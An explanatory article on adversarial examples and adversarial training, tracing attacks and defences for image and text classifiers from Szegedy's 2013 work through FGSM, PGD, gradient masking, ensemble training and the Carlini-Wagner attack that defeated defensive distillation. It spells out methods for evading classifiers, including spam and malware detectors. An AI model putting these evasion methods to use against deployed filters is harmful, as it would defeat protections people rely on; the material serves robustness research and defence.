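# Adversarial training of image and text classifiers, and its extension to several modalities

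## What adversarial examples are and how a classifier is trained on them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, within stated limits, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong even though the correct answer has not changed. The usual example is a photograph that an image classifier puts in the wrong category after every pixel has been changed by an amount too small for a person to notice. In adversarial training, the developer generates such inputs against the model and trains it to label them correctly. Researchers developed the method on images, then extended it to text and later to models that take images and text together. One proposal building on this work is that adversarial training on several input types, known as multi-modal adversarial training, would prepare a system for a broad range of threats.

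Attacks on learned classifiers are older than the term "adversarial examples". Serban, Poll and Visser (2020) recount in *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* that researchers in 2004 were getting spam past simple filters by changing the e-mails. Christian Szegedy and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), which reported that networks with high accuracy on ordinary test images failed on altered images that people could not tell from the originals. They tentatively suggested that such inputs are so improbable that a test set hardly ever contains one, yet so dense that one lies near virtually every test image. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) class these attacks, which target a finished model, as evasion, the subject here, as distinct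 from poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with training.

### Classifiers, losses and gradients

A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list. A computer stores a colour photograph as a list of numbers, with a red, a green and a blue brightness value for each pixel. Each photograph in CIFAR-10, a standard research collection with ten categories, is 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 numbers. The classifier combines these with its own internal numbers, called weights, to compute a score for each label.

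A classifier is trained on examples with known labels. The loss measures how badly the classifier did on one example. It is close to zero when the classifier gave the right label with high confidence, and larger the more it favoured a wrong one. The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights lists, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. A training step moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

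The same method also gives the gradient with respect to the input, which is how fast the loss would rise if each pixel value increased slightly. An attacker uses it to change the picture so that the loss goes up, leaving the weights fixed, whereas a developer trains the classifier by changing the weights to bring the loss down on a fixed picture.

A toy example shows why small changes are enough to change a classifier's output. Suppose a classifier takes 100 pixel values as input, gives each a weight of either +0.2 or −0.2, and labels the picture "cat" when the weighted sum is above zero and "dog" when it is below. One picture has a sum of 0.5, so it is labeled "cat". An attacker lowers every pixel with a positive weight by 0.03 and raises every pixel with a negative weight by the same amount. Each change takes 0.006 off the sum, so all 100 together take off 0.6, and the label becomes "dog".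 Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically shifting the sum by about 0.06.

This is also why adding random noise to the training pictures is a poor defence. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) reports a test of this defence on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Two networks trained with noise misclassified 86.2% and 90.4% of adversarial examples, compared with 89.4% for a network trained without noise. Random testing has a similar weakness. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault, but an attacker searches for it deliberately.

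### Threat models, budgets and accuracy

A claim that a classifier is robust means little without a threat model, which is a description of the attacker's goal, knowledge and capabilities. Carlini and colleagues argue that a defence without one is either impossible or trivially easy to refute, since an attacker with no restrictions could rewrite the model's weights or swap the photograph for a different one.

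An attacker may aim for any wrong answer (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong answer (a targeted attack). In malware detection, the defender may worry much more about malicious programs that pass as harmless than about harmless programs flagged as malicious.

A white-box attacker has full access to the model, including its weights and gradients. A black-box attacker does not, and can at most send inputs and observe the outputs. White-box attackers may be rarer in practice, but researchers prefer to test against them. Cryptographers have long assumed that an attacker knows everything about a system except its keys, which can be replaced, and Carlini and colleagues apply the same principle to testing classifiers. A model that withstands every white-box attack within a threat model also withstands every black-box attack within it, but a model that withstands the black-box attacks may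 still fail against a white-box one.

For images, the attacker is usually limited by a perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), which is the largest change allowed. The size of a change is commonly measured with one of two norms. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one pixel value. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which is ordinary straight-line distance extended to thousands of dimensions. Image files generally store brightness in 256 levels, so the smallest possible change is 1/255 of the range. A common ℓ∞ budget is 8/255, or about 3% of the range.

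Limits on the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms allow different changes to a picture. Moving all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255 stays within an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and produces an ℓ2 change of about 1.74. Raising a single value from zero to full brightness produces a smaller ℓ2 change of 1, but its ℓ∞ change is nearly 32 times that budget.

The budget must be small enough that the change does not alter the correct answer. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, point out that an attacker who may move each pixel by more than half the brightness range can turn any picture uniformly grey, so no classifier can be right. Even a well-chosen norm only approximates what people notice, and real attackers need not respect it. Carlini and colleagues concede that norm-bounded threat models are "highly limited", but defend them because a model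 that fails against norm-bounded attacks will almost certainly fail against more realistic ones. They add that success against norm-bounded attacks does not similarly imply success against realistic ones.

A classifier's clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that it labels correctly, and its robust accuracy is the share that it still labels correctly under a named attack and budget. A CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues had trained adversarially reached a clean accuracy of 87.3% and a robust accuracy of 45.8% under the strongest attack they ran on it, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Under a weaker, one-step attack with the same budget, its robust accuracy was 56.1%. The network's weights were the same in both tests, and only the quality of the attacker's search differed. A robust accuracy obtained from an attack is therefore an upper limit, which a better attack may lower.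 Figures from different threat models also cannot be compared directly. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, makes this point about attack success rates.

### The training objective

Ordinary training looks for the weights that give the lowest expected loss on inputs as they come. Adversarial training replaces the loss on each input with the largest loss that an attacker could reach from it:

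$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\,\big[\,W_{\theta}(x,y)\,\big], \qquad W_{\theta}(x,y)=\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L_{\theta}(x+\delta,\,y)$$

Here θ stands for the weights, x for an input and y for its correct label. L is the ordinary loss, δ is the change the attacker adds to x, and 𝒮 is the set of allowed changes, for instance all those with an ℓ∞ norm of at most 8/255 that keep every pixel within the valid brightness range. W is the largest loss the attacker can reach from x, and 𝔼 is the average over the distribution of inputs and labels.

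The attacker solves the inner problem, the maximum, by finding the allowed change that does the most damage with the weights fixed. The developer solves the outer problem, the minimum, by choosing weights for which even the worst allowed change does little damage. Mądry and colleagues, who put this formulation at the centre of the field, took it from robust optimisation, a branch of mathematics that they trace back to Abraham Wald's work of the 1930s and 1940s. The formulation is attractive because it is meant to protect against a whole class of attacks. If the inner maximum is small for some input, by definition no change in 𝒮 will fool the model on that input.

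That guarantee holds for the true maximum, and nobody can normally compute the true maximum for a large network. Developers settle for a search that follows the input gradient, either in one step (the fast gradient sign method, FGSM) or in many small ones (projected gradient descent, PGD). In practice the objective becomes a loop:

1. Generate. With the weights fixed, take a batch of training inputs and search the allowed set around each for a change that raises the loss.
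2. Label. Give each altered input the label of the original it came from.
3. Update. With the altered inputs fixed, move the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss on them.

The attack then uses the updated weights to generate adversarial examples for the next batch. Goodfellow and colleagues stressed the need to keep regenerating the examples, since one that fooled the classifier before an update may not fool it afterward. They gave clean and adversarial inputs equal weight in the loss, whereas Mądry and colleagues trained only on adversarial inputs. *Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes many later methods as variants of this loop that change how the search starts, which labels the developer uses or how the loss weights the results.

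The update in step 3 uses the gradient at the worst input. For smooth functions, Danskin's theorem shows that this gradient gives the right direction for reducing the worst-case loss, even though the worst input changes with the weights. The theorem does not apply exactly here, because neural networks are not smooth enough and the search finds only an approximately worst input. Mądry and colleagues nevertheless saw the loss on adversarial examples fall consistently in their training runs. The attack adds computation. Their CIFAR-10 search took seven steps, so every batch needed seven gradient calculations for the attack before the one that changed the weights.

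### Pixels and words

The generating and labelling steps both rely on the fact that a pixel can change slightly without changing what the image shows. Text is discrete, so a writer can replace the word "good" or keep it, but can't make it 3% different. *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (2018), a survey of ways to study language models, points out that this makes it unclear how to measure the distance between two sentences, and that there is no direct way to take a gradient with respect to a discrete input.

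An attacker can instead alter embeddings, the vectors by which a model represents words. Vectors are continuous, so the attacker can change them slightly, as with pixels. Zhang, Sheng and colleagues (2019) note in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* that the altered vector generally corresponds to no word. The attacker can pick the nearest real word, but Alzantot and Sharma (2018) object in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* that this assumes readers will not notice when a nearby word replaces the original. Embeddings tend to place words close together when they occur in similar contexts, as "good" and "bad" often do.

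Text researchers therefore need other measures of size. One is edit distance, the smallest number of operations that turns one string into another. The best-known version, Levenshtein distance, counts insertions, deletions and substitutions of single characters. In the sentence "The refund is now available", misspelling the last word as "availble" and changing "now" to "not" are both changes of distance 1, but readers still understand the misspelled sentence, while the second change reverses the meaning.

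Limiting the edit distance does not preserve a text's correct label the way a small ℓ∞ budget preserves an image's. Zhang and colleagues give the example of deleting a negation, which flips the sentiment of a sentence, whereas altering individual pixels does not turn a cat into another animal. They also note that a misspelling is visible and that a spelling checker may correct it before the text reaches the model. Adversarial training can go wrong at step 2 of the loop. If a word swap has changed the meaning, the label copied from the original sentence is wrong, and the update trains the classifier to make a mistake. Much of the work in designing methods for text goes into preventing this.

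### Two ways to widen the range of attacks

"A broad spectrum of threats" can mean two things that are easily confused. One is more kinds of attack on a single type of input. For images, a developer might train against ℓ2 changes as well as ℓ∞ changes, or against geometric changes such as rotations and shifts, which Serban and colleagues list separately from added noise. This enlarges the set 𝒮 in the training objective, while x remains an image. Searching the original 𝒮 more thoroughly strengthens training against the same threat but doesn't add new ones.

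A classifier can also be trained against attacks on several types of input at once. The input x might then be a photograph with its caption, and the attacker has separate limits on changes to the photograph's pixels and to the caption's words. Models such as CLIP, which matches images with captions, can be attacked this way. According to Vassilev and colleagues, most attacks and defences until recently dealt with one input type at a time.

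Training a model on more modalities is different from training it against more kinds of change. A model trained on altered pixels and altered captions may never have been trained on rotated images, and an image classifier trained to resist noise and rotation has not been trained on text at all. Claims of robustness also apply only to the changes they specify. Carlini and colleagues hold that if a defence is claimed to resist ℓ2 changes of up to 1.5, an attack with small ℓ∞ changes outside that limit does not refute the claim, though it may well show that the defence is of limited use.

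When a classifier takes several types of input, one may be much easier to attack than the others. An attacker may find a caption easier to exploit than the photograph it accompanies, for example, and training that treats both alike can leave the caption exposed. *Vulnerability-Aware Robust Multimodal Adversarial Training* (2025) adds a term to the training objective that aims to reduce the vulnerability of each input type and even out the differences between them.

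## One-step attacks and the first hardened image classifiers, 2013 to 2017

Attacks on spam filters came before attacks on deep networks and used simple tricks. Biggio and Roli (2017) recount in *Wild Patterns* that spammers misspelled words that filters associated with spam and added words common in legitimate email. In 2005 they began putting the message in an attached image, and once filters could extract text from images, spammers added random noise to the images.

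Most of that early work dealt with linear classifiers. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (presented in 2013 and posted online in 2017), Biggio, Corona and colleagues used gradients to attack non-linear classifiers too, including small neural networks. Their method changes an input in small steps that lower the classifier's "malicious" score, and moves it back whenever it gets too far from the original. They tested it on detectors of malicious PDF files, where an attacker can add content but can't easily remove any. According to *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018), a review of such attacks, adding fewer than ten keywords was enough to evade a linear detector, and non-linear detectors were also vulnerable, contrary to an earlier report.

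The scores that image researchers published between 2013 and 2017 are out of date. They come from networks that newer ones have replaced, and often from attacks weaker than later ones. They still matter because each changed what researchers believed about the problem.

### The first attack on deep networks

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change that would make a network give an image a chosen wrong label. With pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1, the problem is:

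$$\min_{r}\ \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r)=l, \quad x+r\in[0,1]^m$$

Here x is the image, r the change, f the network's labelling function, l the wrong label and m the number of pixel values. This problem is hard to solve directly, partly because the label changes in jumps and so gives no gradient to follow. They therefore minimised c|r| + L(x+r, l) instead. The loss L(x+r, l) is small when the network is confident in the wrong label, and the constant c sets the weight given to the size of the change. They used L-BFGS, a standard optimiser that needs many gradient calculations, and repeated the search for different values of c to find a small change that still produced the label l. The answer is approximate because a network's loss has many local minima.

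The search worked on every image and network they tried. One small MNIST network had a test error of 1.64%, yet changes averaging about 6% of the brightness range per pixel reduced its accuracy on the training images to zero. Random noise about 17 times larger made the digits hardly readable, but the network still labelled about half of them correctly. These results contradicted an assumption that had seemed safe until then, that a network with good test accuracy would also correctly classify slightly altered versions of each image.

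They also found that adversarial examples transfer, meaning that an example built against one network often fools another. To test this, they split the MNIST training images into two halves and trained separate networks on each. Examples built against a network trained on the first half gave a network trained on the second an error rate of only 5.9%, compared with 2.4% for random noise of similar size. When they scaled the changes up from about 0.06 to 0.1 of the brightness range, the error rose to 43%, compared with 2.7% for noise of that size. The scaled-up examples gave an error rate of 98% on a network trained on the first half but with different layer sizes. Adversarial examples therefore could not be accidents of a single training run, and an attacker with no access to a model could build examples on a substitute and try them on the target.

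They first tried adversarial training as a way to improve ordinary accuracy. They kept a pool of adversarial examples, continually replaced part of it with new ones, and mixed it into the training set. A small MNIST network trained this way had a test error below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for one trained with only a penalty on large weights, and about 1.3% with dropout, which switches off random units during training. The gain appeared only when they also attacked the outputs of the network's inner layers. These error rates are for clean images, so they do not measure whether the network had become harder to attack. The method was slow because each adversarial example required its own optimisation.

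### The linear account and the fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow and colleagues argued in 2014 that adversarial examples arise because deep networks are too linear. Earlier explanations had attributed them to overfitting and extreme non-linearity. The linearity argument starts from a linear classifier like the cat-and-dog example above, whose score is the weighted sum w·x. If each input can change by at most ε, the change ε·sign(w) moves the score furthest. With n inputs and weights of average size m, the score moves by εmn.

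With 1,000 inputs, weights of size 0.1 and ε = 0.01, each input contributes 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, so the total is 1.0. With random signs, the typical total is 0.001 × √1000, or about 0.03. The attack is about 32 times as effective as noise of the same size. This ratio is √n for n inputs, so it would be about 55 for the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture, even though each value still changes by only 0.01.

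Deep networks are not linear, but designers favour components that behave almost linearly because they are easier to train. If the loss is roughly linear near an image, the input gradient plays the part of the weights, and the same reasoning gives the fast gradient sign method:

$$x^{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\!\big(\nabla_x L_\theta(x,y)\big)$$

The fast gradient sign method takes one gradient calculation where L-BFGS takes many. On MNIST, with each pixel changed by up to a quarter of the brightness range (ε = 0.25), a shallow linear classifier misclassified 99.9% of the altered digits. A maxout network, a deep design of the time, misclassified 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6%. This is a large change, but MNIST digits are almost pure black and white, so people can still read them.

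The linear account also offers a reason why adversarial examples transfer between classifiers. Classifiers that learn the same task arrive at similar weights, so a change to the input that causes errors in one tends to cause errors in another. Goodfellow and colleagues checked this with examples built against the maxout network. When both it and a shallow linear classifier got an example wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time. A different kind of shallow model, which responds only near particular points, agreed with the maxout network 54.3% of the time.

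Later work contradicts the strict version of this account. Many networks divide their input space into a large number of regions and are exactly linear within each one, so if the account were strictly true, an image and its FGSM version would lie in the same region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that they do not, and that the FGSM direction passes through more non-linearity than a random one. This rules out exact linearity, but the slope could still stay similar across many regions, which is enough for FGSM to work.

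Because FGSM was cheap, Goodfellow and colleagues could generate fresh examples at every training step. They trained on a weighted sum of the clean and adversarial losses:

$$\alpha\,L_\theta(x,y) + (1-\alpha)\,L_\theta\big(x+\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L_\theta(x,y)),\,y\big)$$

The equal weighting (α = 0.5) was a first guess, and it worked well enough that the researchers didn't try other values. The maxout network's error on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Its error on clean images also fell, from 0.94% to 0.84%, and a larger network averaged 0.78% over five runs. Adversarial training now looked practical and seemed to improve accuracy on clean images too.

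In the same experiment, examples built against the original network fooled the hardened one 19.6% of the time, slightly more often than the 17.9% for examples built against the hardened network itself. This is odd, because an attacker with full access to a network should do at least as well as one without it. The gap is small, but it suggests that FGSM was failing to find some image changes that would fool the hardened network.

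### ImageNet and label leaking

MNIST was an easy test of robustness. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) rounded every pixel to black or white before passing the image to an ordinary network. Without adversarial training, the network's error under a many-step attack with ε = 0.3 was at most 11.4%. No similarly simple defence is known for colour photographs.

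Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, took adversarial training to ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 categories. They trained Inception v3, a leading image network of the time, on 50 machines. In each batch of 32 images they replaced 16 with adversarial versions, which counted for 0.3 as much in the loss as clean ones. Networks trained with a fixed ε resisted only that value, so they drew a new ε for each image, up to 16 of the 256 brightness levels. They also used a variant of FGSM that steps towards the label the network considers least likely:

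$$x^{\text{adv}} = x - \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\!\big(\nabla_x L_\theta(x,y_{\text{LL}})\big)$$

Against this one-step attack with ε = 16, accuracy rose from 29.5% to 73.9%. Accuracy on clean images fell from 78.4% to 77.6%, contrary to the impression that adversarial training improves it. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that adversarial training reduces overfitting. This helps on a small dataset such as MNIST, but their networks could not fit all of ImageNet even without adversarial training.

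The gains did not carry over to iterative attacks, which take many steps and include PGD. After twenty steps towards the least likely label, again with ε = 16, the hardened network's accuracy was 1.5%, compared with 0.7% for the ordinary one. Against an iterative attack that moved away from the correct label, the hardened network did slightly worse than the ordinary one, at 23.2% compared with 25.9%. Training on iterative examples took a lot of computation and brought no benefit. Kurakin and colleagues found that larger adversarially trained networks were generally more robust, so they thought that much larger networks might be necessary.

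Kurakin and colleagues chose the least likely label partly because a network trained on plain FGSM examples scored higher on attacked photographs (88.7% with ε = 8) than on clean ones (76.6%). They call this effect label leaking. FGSM computes its gradient from the correct label, so the pattern it adds to a picture depends on that label. The pattern is simple and predictable enough for the network to learn to recognise it and infer the correct label.

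The effect disappeared when the attack did not use the correct label; with the least-likely-label method, the corresponding scores were 77.3% and 73.4%. It also disappeared with iterative attacks, whose changes are more varied. When they re-examined the hardened MNIST classifier of 2014, they found that it had also leaked, on 79 of 10,000 test images, too few for anyone to have noticed. They advised testers to avoid attacks that rely on the correct label and to use the network's predicted label instead. High accuracy on adversarial examples was no longer sufficient evidence of robustness, because the network might have learned to recognise the attack.

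Iterative adversarial examples transferred between models less often than one-step examples. Kurakin and colleagues built examples with ε = 16 against one copy of Inception v3, kept those that fooled it, and tested them on a second copy trained from different random weights. The second copy was fooled by 56% to 58% of the FGSM examples, but by only 13% to 15% of those made with iterative steps towards the least likely label. That iterative attack had fooled the first copy more than 99% of the time. The team concluded that a black-box attacker would have to rely on one-step examples, which their hardened network could resist.

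### How one-step training masks gradients

Tramèr and colleagues, who included Kurakin and Goodfellow, showed that this conclusion was wrong. They attacked the hardened Inception v3 with one-step examples, using the least-likely-label method and ε = 16. The network's error rate was 22.0% on clean images, 26.6% on examples built against the network itself, and 36.3% on examples built against a different, undefended network. Inception ResNet v2, hardened in the same way, showed the same pattern, with error rates of 21.4% and 31.0% under the two attacks. The 2014 MNIST experiment had shown the same oddity, but the gap between the two error rates was about six times as large here.

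Their explanation is that the objective in one-step training replaces the worst change within the budget with whatever change the one-step attack finds. A network can lower its loss on such examples by becoming robust, or by changing the shape of the loss around each image so that the attack finds only weak adversarial examples. Suppose that making a picture brighter by ε would raise the loss to 5, while making it darker by ε would leave it at 0.2. A small dip in the loss for pictures slightly brighter than the original is enough to reverse the gradient. FGSM then takes its whole step towards darker and reaches a loss of 0.2, so the training loss is low even though the brighter picture still fools the network.

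Tramèr and colleagues measured this effect, called gradient masking, by comparing the loss reached by a one-step attack with that reached by an iterative attack. On ordinary Inception v3, the one-step attack achieved 19% of the iterative attack's loss on average, so the linear approximation was already rough. On the hardened version, it achieved 7%. The hardened model's gradients were larger on average (0.17 compared with 0.10) but pointed in less useful directions.

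If the distortion is confined to the immediate surroundings of each image, an attacker can step out of it before computing the gradient. Tramèr and colleagues moved every pixel up or down at random by α, and used the rest of the budget for a normal one-step attack from there:

$$x' = x + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\!\big(\mathcal{N}(0,I)\big), \qquad x^{\text{adv}} = x' + (\varepsilon-\alpha)\,\operatorname{sign}\!\big(\nabla_{x'} L_\theta(x',y)\big)$$

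𝒩(0, I) is a vector of independent random numbers, and the attack uses only their signs. With α set to half of ε and the least-likely-label version of the second step, the hardened network's error rose from 26.6% to 64.8%. Two gradient steps without the random move gave 58.3%, so using the first half of the budget for a random step helped the attacker more than using it to follow the network's own gradient.

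In their tests, training on these randomised examples still left a network vulnerable to a multi-step attack. An MNIST network trained this way was over 90% accurate against the attack used in training, but 18.0% accurate against 20 steps of PGD. Researchers later returned to one-step training with a random start and had more success.

### Borrowing examples from other models

The masking arises because the network being trained affects the strength of the attack against it. A stronger attack is harder for the network to weaken, but it takes a lot of computation. Tramèr and colleagues proposed a method that takes less, ensemble adversarial training, in which some of the adversarial examples come from other networks that are already trained. For each batch, the developer randomly picks either the current network or one of the trained ones as the source. The trained networks never change, so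 the current network can't weaken their examples and has to classify them correctly. Because adversarial examples transfer between networks, these examples are a reasonable stand-in for the worst case.

They tested the result with five attacks run on networks not used in the training. The error rates below are percentages for ε = 16, and the last column gives the highest error over all the transferred attacks.

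| Network and training | Clean images | One-step white-box attack | Worst transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, ordinary | 22.0 | 69.6 | 51.2 |
| Inception v3, one-step | 22.0 | 26.6 | 40.8 |
| Inception v3, ensemble (two outside networks) | 23.6 | 30.0 | 34.0 |
| Inception ResNet v2, ordinary | 19.6 | 50.7 | 44.4 |
| Inception ResNet v2, one-step | 19.8 | 21.4 | 34.5 |
| Inception ResNet v2, ensemble | 20.2 | 26.0 | 27.0 |

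Ensemble training gave the best protection against transferred attacks in both designs, but slightly lowered accuracy on clean images. It also reduced the masking, and on Inception v3 the one-step attack reached 13% of the iterative attack's loss, up from 7%. Adding a third outside network lowered the highest error under transferred attacks only from 34.0% to 33.4%, while the white-box error rose from 30.0% to 43.3%. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that most of the benefit came from separating the attack from the network being trained, and that more varied examples added little.

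Ensemble training protected networks only against black-box attacks. Against white-box attacks with several steps, or with a random first step, the ensemble-trained networks did about as badly as the one-step-trained ones. Tramèr and colleagues proved a bound on the error under future black-box attacks, but it holds only if those attacks are not much stronger, on average, than the ones used in training. They did not test attackers who refine their examples by querying the target.

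The method had a wider trial in a public contest that Google Brain organised for the 2017 NIPS machine-learning conference. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes how entrants submitted attacks and defences that were then run against each other. The ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2 came first of 70 defences in the first development round, with an average accuracy of 95.3% on a deliberately easy set of images. Tramèr and colleagues then released it publicly so that later entrants could attack it with full access, and most of the leading entries in the final round built on it. The eventual winner, which used a different technique to remove adversarial noise, also averaged 95.3%, but some attacks cut its accuracy to 11.8%. The defence with the highest worst-case accuracy across the submitted attacks, 53.6%, altered each image at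 random before passing it to the ensemble-trained network.

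## Multi-step training and the failure of rival image defences, 2017 to 2019

One-step adversarial training produced networks that resisted the attack used in training but failed against multi-step attacks. In 2017 Mądry and colleagues trained networks against a multi-step attack, projected gradient descent (PGD). Over the next year new attacks defeated most competing image defences, but not PGD training. Networks trained with PGD made more mistakes on ordinary images, and researchers disagreed about whether the loss of accuracy was avoidable.

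### Projected gradient descent

PGD repeats the FGSM step with a smaller step size and corrects any overshoot:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\!\big(\nabla_{x} L_\theta(x^{t},y)\big)\Big)$$

Here xᵗ is the image after t steps, α is the step size, and Π moves the image to the nearest point in the allowed set around the original x. With an ℓ∞ budget, Π just clips each pixel value to its limits independently. The search starts at a random point in the allowed set, for the same reason as in the randomised one-step attack of Tramèr and colleagues.

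Suppose a pixel has a brightness of 100 on a scale from 0 to 255. With a budget of 8/255, it may take any value from 92 to 108. The table shows its brightness over five steps of 2/255.

| Search begins at | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original picture | 100 | 102 | 104 | 106 | 108 | 110 → 108 |
| A random point | 103 | 105 | 107 | 109 → 108 | 106 | 108 |

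In the first row, the gradient points towards a brighter pixel at every step, and the projection has no effect until step 5. In the second row, the pixel starts closer to its limit and overshoots at step 3. By step 4, the other pixels have also moved, the gradient for this pixel has changed sign, and it moves back inside the limit. FGSM would have moved the pixel straight to 108 and left it there.

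The loss has many local maxima within the allowed set, and PGD may stop at any of them. To find out how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points on each of several test images. The end points lay far apart, but their losses were similar, with no extreme outliers. The team conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better than PGD, and that a network trained to resist PGD would therefore resist all such attacks. The experiments support this conjecture but do not prove it, and the team acknowledged that isolated points with a much higher loss could exist where gradient searches rarely go.

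### What Danskin's theorem covers

Danskin's theorem is what allows the developer to hold the worst change, δ*, fixed during the weight update, even though δ* itself depends on the weights. If the loss is smooth in the weights and a single change is the worst, then

$$\nabla_\theta W_\theta(x,y) = \nabla_\theta L_\theta(x+\delta^{*},\,y)$$

Training real networks breaks these conditions. Common components have kinks, where the slope jumps. The ReLU, for example, outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive inputs through unchanged, so it has a kink at zero. Mądry and colleagues argue that kinks occupy so little of the space that training almost never lands on one. A more serious problem is that PGD finds a local maximum, which may not be the global one. The researchers reply that this point is still the worst within some smaller region, so the update lowers the loss against an attacker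 confined to that region. The argument does not cover the other perturbations that the budget allows.

A further difficulty arises when two different changes are equally bad, because an update that lowers the loss on one can raise it on the other. Mądry and colleagues state that the gradient at any worst change gives a direction for lowering W, but their proof shows only that moving the weights along this gradient raises W. This does not imply that moving them the opposite way lowers it. The case for PGD training therefore rests mainly on the steady fall in adversarial loss seen in practice.

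### Capacity and results

A robust classifier needs a more complicated boundary than an ordinary one, and so a larger network, because it has to separate the whole boxes of allowed changes around the training pictures, not just the pictures themselves. On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues began with a very small network and kept doubling its size. The smallest networks learned to classify digits under ordinary training but gave every digit the same label under PGD training.

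The CIFAR-10 experiments compared a standard residual network with a version whose layers were ten times wider. All figures are accuracies in percent, and the attacks have an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

| Network and training | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width, ordinary | 92.7 | 27.5 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Standard width, FGSM | 87.4 | 90.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Standard width, PGD | 79.4 | 51.7 | 47.1 | 43.7 |
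| Ten times wider, ordinary | 95.2 | 32.7 | 4.1 | 3.5 |
| Ten times wider, FGSM | 90.3 | 95.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Ten times wider, PGD | 87.3 | 56.1 | 50.0 | 45.8 |

The FGSM-trained networks scored higher on FGSM-attacked pictures than on clean ones, a sign of label leaking, and PGD fooled them every time. The PGD-trained networks lost only a few points of accuracy when the attacker took 20 steps instead of the seven used in training. Widening the network raised robust accuracy by only about two points, but it reduced the loss of clean accuracy from 13.3 points to 7.9. Mądry and colleagues called the CIFAR-10 result "still far from satisfactory" and expected larger networks to improve it. Developers have since gone well beyond it with larger networks and more training data.

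The MNIST result looked much better. When attacks could change each pixel by up to 0.3 of the brightness range, the PGD-trained network kept an accuracy of 89.3% against 100 steps of PGD with 20 restarts, and it scored 98.8% on clean digits. Mądry and colleagues inspected its weights and found that the first layer used only three of its 32 filters, each with a single non-zero weight. These filters act as brightness thresholds, so small changes to dark pixels have no effect. Thresholding suits black-and-white digits, much like the rounding defence that Tramèr and colleagues tested, but its success there is little evidence that it would work on photographs. When the researchers built such features into a network by hand, PGD fooled it on every test digit, so thresholds alone did not explain the result either.

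These findings differ from those of Kurakin and colleagues, who saw no benefit from training on iterative examples but used ImageNet and batches in which half the images were clean.

### The Carlini and Wagner attack

Before PGD training, defensive distillation was the most promising defence. The developer trains one network, records the probabilities it gives to every label, and trains a second network of the same design to reproduce them. Its inventors had reported that this cut an attack's success rate from 95% to 0.5%. *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) reported that it also resisted FGSM.

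The protection came from how the network computes its probabilities. Its last layer produces a raw score, or logit, zᵢ for each label, and the softmax function converts the logits to probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

T is a constant called the temperature. In defensive distillation, the developer trains the network at a high temperature, such as 100, then sets it to 1 when the network is in use. Because training divides the logits by 100, the network learns to produce logits about 100 times larger than usual, and they stay that large when the division is removed. A gap of 5 between two logits gives the leading label a probability of 99.3%. With a gap of 500, the other label's probability is so small that it rounds to zero in ordinary 32-bit precision. The gradient also rounds to zero, so an attack that follows it cannot change the input.

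Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, scaled the logits back down, made two other small changes to an existing attack, and produced the wrong label they wanted on 96.4% of MNIST images. They then designed a stronger general attack, which Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe in versions for several measures of size. The ℓ2 version looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label t:

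$$\min_{\delta}\; \|\delta\|_2^2 + c\, f(x+\delta), \qquad f(x')=\max\!\Big(\max_{i\neq t} Z_i(x') - Z_t(x'),\; -\kappa\Big)$$

Z(x′) denotes the logits. The function f measures how far the logit for label t is below the highest other logit, and it stops falling once t's logit is higher by a margin κ. The attacker can raise κ to get more confident mistakes. Because f uses logits, its gradient remains usable even when the softmax saturates. A change of variables keeps every pixel within the valid range without clipping, and a search over 20 values of c balances the size of the change against the attack's success.

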